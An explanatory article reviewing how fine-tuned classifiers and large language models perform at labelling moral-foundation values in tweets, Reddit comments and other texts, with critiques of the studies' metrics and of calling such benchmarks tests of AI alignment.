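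Mformer, which Nguyen and colleagues published in 2024, has a simpler design. They pooled the Twitter and Reddit corpora with 34,262 sentences from news articles and fine-tuned five copies of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, one for each foundation. A single model for all five did worse, as Trager and colleagues and Preniqi and colleagues also found. On held-out texts, Mformer's AUC was between 0.83 and 0.85 for every foundation. It was highest on tweets, at up to 0.91, and lowest on news sentences, at 0.71 to 0.75. The news labels are probably noisier because annotators highlighted passages in whole articles, which Nguyen and colleagues then cut into sentences.

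Mformer's scores are not comparable with the earlier baselines, because Nguyen and colleagues count a label if at least one annotator gave it. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025) follows the same rule for both corpora. Under this rule, about 41% of tweets count as care, compared with about 16% by majority vote. Labelling every tweet as care would therefore give an F1 score of 0.58 instead of 0.28.

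### The standing in September 2026

The latest comparison comes from Fu and Rizoiu, whose classifier CHARM builds on Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned the model to recognise the five foundations, using 30% of Mformer's training data and a multilingual set of 3,245 tweets about hate speech. They then added three signals: the words that human annotators had marked as the reason for a label, scores from a word list for the seven domains of morality-as-cooperation, and a prediction of whether the text is hate speech.

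| Test material | Mformer F1 | CHARM F1 | Mformer AUC | CHARM AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sources used in training both* | | | | |
| Tweets | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Reddit comments | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| News sentences | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| *Sources new to both* | | | | |
| Short descriptions of wrongdoing | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Debate arguments | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
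| Rules based on chatbot replies | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Rules of everyday conduct | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Brazilian Instagram comments | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.82 |

Mformer leads on tweets and CHARM on everything else. CHARM's lead on Reddit may be smaller than it looks, since another table in the same paper gives its F1 there as 0.69. Both classifiers have lower F1 scores on all the new sources than on tweets or Reddit comments. The AUCs fall less consistently, and on debate arguments they are about as high as on the corpora. Some of the low F1 scores therefore probably come from rarer labels or badly placed cutoffs.

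Fu and Rizoiu also retrained CHARM with one source left out each time. Without the Twitter corpus, its AUC on tweets fell from 0.87 to 0.55, and without the Reddit corpus, its AUC on Reddit comments fell from 0.91 to 0.55, both close to chance. Unstable training may explain some of these drops, because leaving out the Reddit corpus, which supplied under a fifth of the training texts, also cut the AUC on debate arguments from 0.87 to 0.59. Leaving out the hate speech set raised F1 on tweets to 0.77, level with Mformer. CHARM's deficit on tweets therefore seems to come from the extra training data, which helps it elsewhere.

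### What the errors mean for studies of behaviour

Researchers mostly want these classifiers for studying what people do. In *Moralization in Social Networks and the Emergence of Violence during Protests*, Mooijman, Hoover and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on 4,800 hand-labelled tweets. They then used it to classify 18 million tweets from cities with protests over the death of Freddie Gray as moral or non-moral. Days with violent protests had 1.88 times as many moral tweets as days without protests, while days with peaceful protests showed no clear increase. The total number of tweets rose by only about 8% on violent days, so heavier use of Twitter doesn't explain the difference.

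People may have condemned the violence after it happened. To check the order of events, Mooijman and colleagues compared hourly counts of moral tweets with hourly arrests in Baltimore, an imperfect stand-in for violence. Moral tweets helped to predict later arrests beyond what earlier arrests predicted, but arrests also helped to predict later moral tweets. An increase of one standard deviation in the logged number of moral tweets over four hours was associated with 27% more arrests in the next hour. Mooijman and colleagues call the results "suggestive", which seems right for data from one city over a few weeks.

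Random errors by the classifier largely cancel out over 18 million tweets, but systematic errors don't. Their effect depends on whether the error rates stay the same from day to day. If they do, a real difference looks smaller than it is. Suppose that 10% of tweets are moral on a quiet day, and that the classifier finds 70% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would report 11.5%. If the true share doubled to 20%, it would report 18%, which is only 1.57 times as much.

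Now suppose the true share stays at 10%, but tweets on violent days are full of words like "riot" and "police", and the classifier wrongly flags 15% of the non-moral ones. The measured share would be 20.5%, an apparent 1.78-fold increase with no change in moral language. This is nearly as large as the effect in the study. Testing the classifier on tweets from all days together could miss the problem. Researchers would need to hand-label random samples from violent and quiet days and compare the error rates.

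Fu and Rizoiu used CHARM to study retweets about COVID-19 from March and April 2020. They built a moral profile of each user from that user's most strongly moral tweets. They then predicted whether one user had retweeted another more than five times or was connected to them only through a third user. Adding the moral profiles to their other data, which included follower counts and activity, raised the AUC only from 0.90 to 0.92. A model using only the author's moral profile had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.72 for one using only the retweeter's. Fu and Rizoiu conclude that the author's moral framing matters more, but the author's profile may instead help the model identify the kinds of account that get many retweets.

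Users also tended to retweet people with similar moral profiles, most of all for loyalty (a correlation of 0.46). Classifier errors could inflate this figure. If CHARM labels tweets about some topic as loyalty by mistake, two users who tweet about that topic will seem to share a moral concern. Fu and Rizoiu checked CHARM against three annotators on 100 of the tweets, and its average AUC was 0.84. But by majority vote, only five of those tweets expressed loyalty and six expressed betrayal, too few to show how well CHARM measures the loyalty foundation.

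The choice of classifier can also change a study's conclusions. Nguyen and colleagues repeated their earlier analysis of r/AmItheAsshole using Mformer instead of a word list. The word list had identified every foundation except fairness as prominent in posts about family and marriage, but Mformer identified only loyalty. The two methods gave different results for most of the study's 47 topics.

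## Do large language models label moral values as well as trained annotators?

In the revised version of *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*, Trager and colleagues conclude that large language models "continue to lag behind" fine-tuned encoders, which are smaller models such as BERT that analyse text but don't write it. Their experiment supports this for the two large language models they tested, but both were small and dated from 2024. Studies of stronger models have reached conflicting conclusions, mostly because they treat different labels as correct.

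### Small models on the Reddit corpus

Trager and colleagues tested Llama3-8B and Ministral-8B, two open models with about 8 billion parameters each. They prompted the models for one label at a time or all labels at once, with either no labelled examples (zero-shot) or five. They also fine-tuned Llama by training only a small set of added parameters.

When Llama assigned one label at a time, its F1 for care was 0.40 without examples, 0.43 with five and 0.54 after fine-tuning, compared with 0.62 for BERT. The table presents the language models more favorably because it shows, for each label, the best of the eight prompted results and the better of the two fine-tuned ones. The first column of figures is approximate and derived from the paper's label counts.

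| Label | Labelling every comment | Best prompted model | Fine-tuned Llama | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Equality | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Proportionality | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Loyalty | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Authority | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Purity | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Thin morality | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.39 |

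BERT still scored highest on every label. On thin morality, the prompted models did hardly better than a program that applies the label to everything. How the models were prompted also mattered a great deal. Without examples in the prompt, Ministral's score for care rose from 0.24 to 0.41 when it had to give all the labels at once, while Llama's fell from 0.40 to 0.28. Both changes are larger than the gap between the fine-tuned Llama and BERT.

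The appendix's precision and recall figures for the language models look unreliable. Precision is exactly 0.01 above F1 in 67 of 70 cases, and recall is nearly always slightly below F1. Separate measurements would be unlikely to produce such a regular pattern, so readers can't use these figures to tell whether the models applied labels too often or too rarely.

The experiment also doesn't show that encoders are better in general. In Fu and Rizoiu's tests, CHARM, a fine-tuned Llama, beat the encoder-based Mformer on Reddit comments. There appears to be no published test of the strongest models of 2026 on either corpus.

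### The argument over models as annotators

Labelling thousands of posts by hand is slow, so psychologists would like to know whether a model can do it. Two papers from the summer of 2024 differed on this. In *GPT is an effective tool for multilingual psychological text analysis*, Rathje, Mirea and colleagues (2024) reported that GPT could detect various psychological constructs accurately in 12 languages, judged against human annotators, with simple prompts and no training data. They presented it as an alternative to inaccurate word lists and hard-to-train classifiers. Abdurahman, Atari, Dehghani and colleagues (2024) were more wary in *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research*. According to Trager and colleagues, this team ran language models and older methods on posts from the Reddit corpus and found systematic differences between machine and human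 labels.

Both sides can be right, because a model may be much better than a word list and still differ from people in a consistent direction that distorts a study's results. The dispute is also partly outdated, since it concerned models that are now several generations old.

Some of the weakness came from the prompts. Rathje and colleagues had asked GPT-4 about one foundation at a time. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MoVa*, asked the smaller GPT-4o-mini for all five at once and got better results on the Reddit corpus, where F1 rose from 0.21 to 0.43 for authority and from 0.14 to 0.38 for purity. They also tried asking about one foundation at a time while telling the model which of the other four it had already assigned. This recovered most of the improvement, which suggests that a model labels one foundation better when it takes the others into account. Adding definitions, examples,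 a word list or a request for reasoning made no significant difference. Asking for all the labels at once may not suit weaker models, though, since Llama3-8B did worse that way on six of the seven Reddit labels.

Fu and Rizoiu ran the MoVa prompt themselves, along with a plain prompt for Qwen-32B, an open Chinese model. Without any training examples, MoVa scored 0.57 on tweets and 0.48 on Reddit comments, and Qwen scored 0.47 and 0.40. MoVa did about as well as the fine-tuned MoralBERT but much worse than CHARM, which scored 0.72 on both.

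MoVa, however, beat CHARM on three of the five new sources, which none of the classifiers had trained on. Qwen had the best score on short descriptions of wrongdoing (0.79, against 0.67 for CHARM). Fine-tuning probably teaches a classifier something about morality, but also the topics and patterns of a particular corpus, which don't help with other text. A good prompt is now a reasonable place to start for a researcher with a new kind of text and no labelled examples.

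### Two verdicts on the same model

In July and August 2025, Maciej Skorski and Alina Landowska published two studies that seem to contradict each other. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* reports that language models miss much of the moral content in both corpora, while *Beyond Human Judgment* reports that the models miss far less than people do. Both studies tested Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had released that May.

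In the first study, Skorski and Landowska compared Claude and several smaller models with DeBERTa, a newer relative of BERT, which they fine-tuned on four fifths of each corpus. They counted a label as correct if at least one annotator had given it. Claude's F1 ranged from 0.33 to 0.61 on Reddit and from 0.42 to 0.67 on Twitter, while DeBERTa's ranged from 0.44 to 0.71 on Reddit and from 0.67 to 0.79 on Twitter. Even when DeBERTa was trained on the other corpus, it scored higher than Claude in eight of the ten comparisons, though one of those eight differences was very small.

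More elaborate prompts had mixed effects. GPT-4o-mini's F1 for fairness on tweets rose from 0.36 to 0.56. Claude missed 42% of purity tweets instead of 65%, but its false alarm rate rose from 10% to 22%. One set of these results contains an error, since the Reddit figures for o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku are identical to the last digit.

The comparison also favors DeBERTa unfairly. For authority in Reddit comments, the table lists DeBERTa's miss rate as 14% but its recall as 64%, which would mean a miss rate of 36%. The two figures must come from different cutoffs, perhaps each chosen to suit its measure, whereas the language models gave a single yes or no. Skorski and Landowska provide better evidence by plotting DeBERTa's errors at every cutoff, and the language models still performed worse.

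For the second study, they dropped the rule that one vote is enough and used their model of annotators' error rates, which gives little weight to a lone vote from someone who often disagrees with the other annotators. They treated each language model as another annotator and estimated its error rates in the same way. For each foundation, the table shows the share of posts expressing it that Claude missed, according to each study.

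| Foundation | Reddit, one vote is enough | Reddit, weighted votes | Twitter, one vote is enough | Twitter, weighted votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 32% | 5% | 25% | 7% |
| Fairness | 49% | 12% | 32% | 9% |
| Loyalty | 54% | 9% | 68% | 20% |
| Authority | 57% | 17% | 58% | 15% |
| Purity | 70% | 8% | 65% | 8% |

The prompts may have differed somewhat, but the choice of reference answer could produce gaps of this size by itself. Suppose two or more annotators see purity in 60 comments, and only one annotator sees it in another 100. A model finds purity in 55 of the first group and 20 of the second. It has missed 53% of the purity comments (85 of 160) if one vote is enough, but only 8% (5 of 60) if the lone votes are treated as mistakes.

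The first rule is a poor basis for comparing models with people, because an annotator's own vote makes any label they add correct. A third rule favours the models. Skorski and Landowska describe an earlier study by Bulla and colleagues (2025) that took a strict majority as the truth, dropped the ambiguous cases and found that language models did better than people.

The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do, because the first compares language models with a fine-tuned classifier and the second compares them with individual annotators. A model can do worse than the classifier and still do better than an individual annotator. The first study's results don't support its broader claim that they reveal "fundamental limitations" in the models' moral reasoning. They mainly show that Claude seldom adds a label that only one person in three or four would add.

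### How good is "top 25%"?

Skorski and Landowska conclude that language models typically rank among the top quarter of annotators. The ranking uses balanced accuracy, which averages the share of posts expressing a foundation that an annotator labels and the share of other posts that the annotator correctly leaves unlabelled. On Reddit, Claude scored between 80% and 91% on the five foundations, while the average annotator scored between 69% and 76%. Claude ranked first or second out of seven, since the data included only six human annotators. Claude did no better than people at judging whether a comment expressed any foundation (74%, against a human average of 75%), and Llama 4 Maverick scored only 62%.

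When a label is rare, balanced accuracy favours those who apply it freely. Claude missed 8% of purity comments and wrongly applied the label to 9.5% of the others, while the average annotator missed 55% and wrongly labelled 3.7%. Suppose that 20 comments in 1,000 express purity, which is close to the majority-vote rate. Claude would find 18 of them and wrongly label about 93 others, for an F1 of 0.28. The average annotator would find 9 and wrongly label about 36, for an F1 of 0.27, so the two would be nearly equal on F1 despite Claude's 21-point lead in balanced accuracy.

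The method is also partly circular, because each language model's answers help determine the estimated truth it is scored against. A model that labels every post could have considerable influence on that estimate, since each person labels only some of the posts.

Skorski and Landowska checked some posts in which the models had found much more moral content than the annotators, and an independent expert sided with the models in most cases. Their published examples are less persuasive. In one, a commenter calls a therapist's breach of confidence immoral and disrespectful. Claude applied all five foundations, including purity, on the grounds that the comment treats confidentiality as sacred. No annotator had chosen any of them. The annotators may have marked the comment as thin morality, which the study doesn't count, and their guide warns against reading so much into a text. Claude's prompt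 didn't include the guide and only told it to classify texts as an expert in moral psychology, so some of its disagreement with the annotators reflects different instructions.

Safety filters can also interfere with labelling. In a side test, Microsoft's Azure service refused about 10% of the tweets for abusive or sexual language, and the refused tweets are unlikely to be a random sample. Newer models, especially small ones, are not always better annotators. GPT-5 mini, the newest model in the study, labelled only news texts, where it did worse than the other three models on every foundation.

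### Copying a single annotator

Trager and colleagues also tried to make models label comments the way a particular person would. They showed models such as Qwen3-30B up to 30 comments with that person's labels. For comparison, they gave models definitions and a procedure based on the annotation guide.

The better approach depended on the measure. For one annotator, Qwen3-30B with 30 examples had a higher Jaccard score than GPT-OSS-20B with the definitions (0.70 versus 0.60), but a lower macro F1 (0.25 versus 0.32). For each comment, the Jaccard score divides the number of labels that the model and the annotator share by the number that either used. If neither assigns a foundation, the comment counts as a perfect match. Since about six in ten comments are non-moral, a model that labeled every comment non-moral would score about 0.6. The same model would get a macro F1 of 0, because macro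 F1 averages the F1 scores of the separate foundations.

The paper's main text reports "modest gains" from personalisation, but its appendix more fairly calls the study inconclusive. The design couldn't have settled whether personalisation helps, because the models given an annotator's examples differed from those given definitions in more than their knowledge of the annotator. A better test would give the same model the same number of examples from a different annotator. Ren and colleagues' work on the Twitter corpus, which found learnable differences between annotators, remains better evidence that models can imitate individual annotators.

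### Asking models to point to their evidence

*MFTCXplain* tests whether models can also identify the words that justify a label. Trager and Francielle Vargas led the project. Its 3,000 tweets come from existing hate speech datasets in English, Italian, Persian and Portuguese, not from the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, and about half are hate speech. Annotators gave each moral tweet up to three of the ten virtues and vices and highlighted the words behind each choice. The team asked Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o mini to do the same and to classify each tweet as hate speech or not.

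The models were fairly good at recognising hate speech, with F1 scores from 0.61 to 0.84. They scored only 0.18 to 0.44 on moral labels, even though a prediction counted as correct if it matched any of the annotator's labels. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o mini's score in Italian from 0.38 to 0.44 but lowered it in English from 0.25 to 0.20. The words the models picked out overlapped only partly with the annotators' choices. One reason is that the models highlighted longer passages.

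These low scores are hard to interpret because only the Portuguese tweets had two annotators. In the other three languages, a model's "error" is a disagreement with one person. The two Portuguese annotators agreed well, but this was after they had discussed their disagreements.

The annotators also rarely labeled hate speech non-moral, whereas the Twitter corpus's annotators gave that label to about 90% of its hate speech tweets. The two sets of tweets come from different sources, and many in the older set may not be hateful. But the difference is so large that the two groups of annotators probably also disagreed about whether contempt for a group is a moral judgment, in which case no model could agree with both.

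### Is this a test of alignment?

Trager and colleagues present the Reddit corpus as a benchmark for "AI alignment evaluation" as well as for classification. Alignment usually means that an AI system acts in keeping with human values or intentions, but the corpus only tests whether a model recognises the values that people express. A model could do this without being aligned, just as a con artist may see clearly that a victim is loyal to family and exploit that loyalty. Trager and colleagues are more careful in a checklist at the end of the paper than in the abstract, and state there that the benchmark doesn't evaluate moral reasoning or whether a moral judgment is correct.

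Recognising moral values still matters for some systems. A model that moderates a forum may treat a religious post as abuse if it can't recognise an appeal to purity. But a high score would be weak evidence of the model's own moral judgments. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, put questions based on Moral Foundations Theory to models from most major providers. Their answers relied on different foundations from those of a representative human sample, and the differences grew as the models became more capable. A more capable model might therefore label the Reddit corpus better while its own judgments differ more from most people's. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Nunes and colleagues on the gap between the abstract principles that models endorse and their judgments of concrete cases.

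Comparing a model's verdicts with people's is closer to a test of alignment, though the two can agree for different reasons. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) reports that models match human verdicts on real dilemmas when people largely agree, but do worse when people are divided. Machidon (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, collected verdicts and reasons from people and models on 500 moral questions. The models often agreed with the human majority but gave different weight to considerations such as harm, promises and desert. The Reddit corpus can't show such differences, because its annotators recorded which concerns a comment expressed, not what they themselves thought was right or why.
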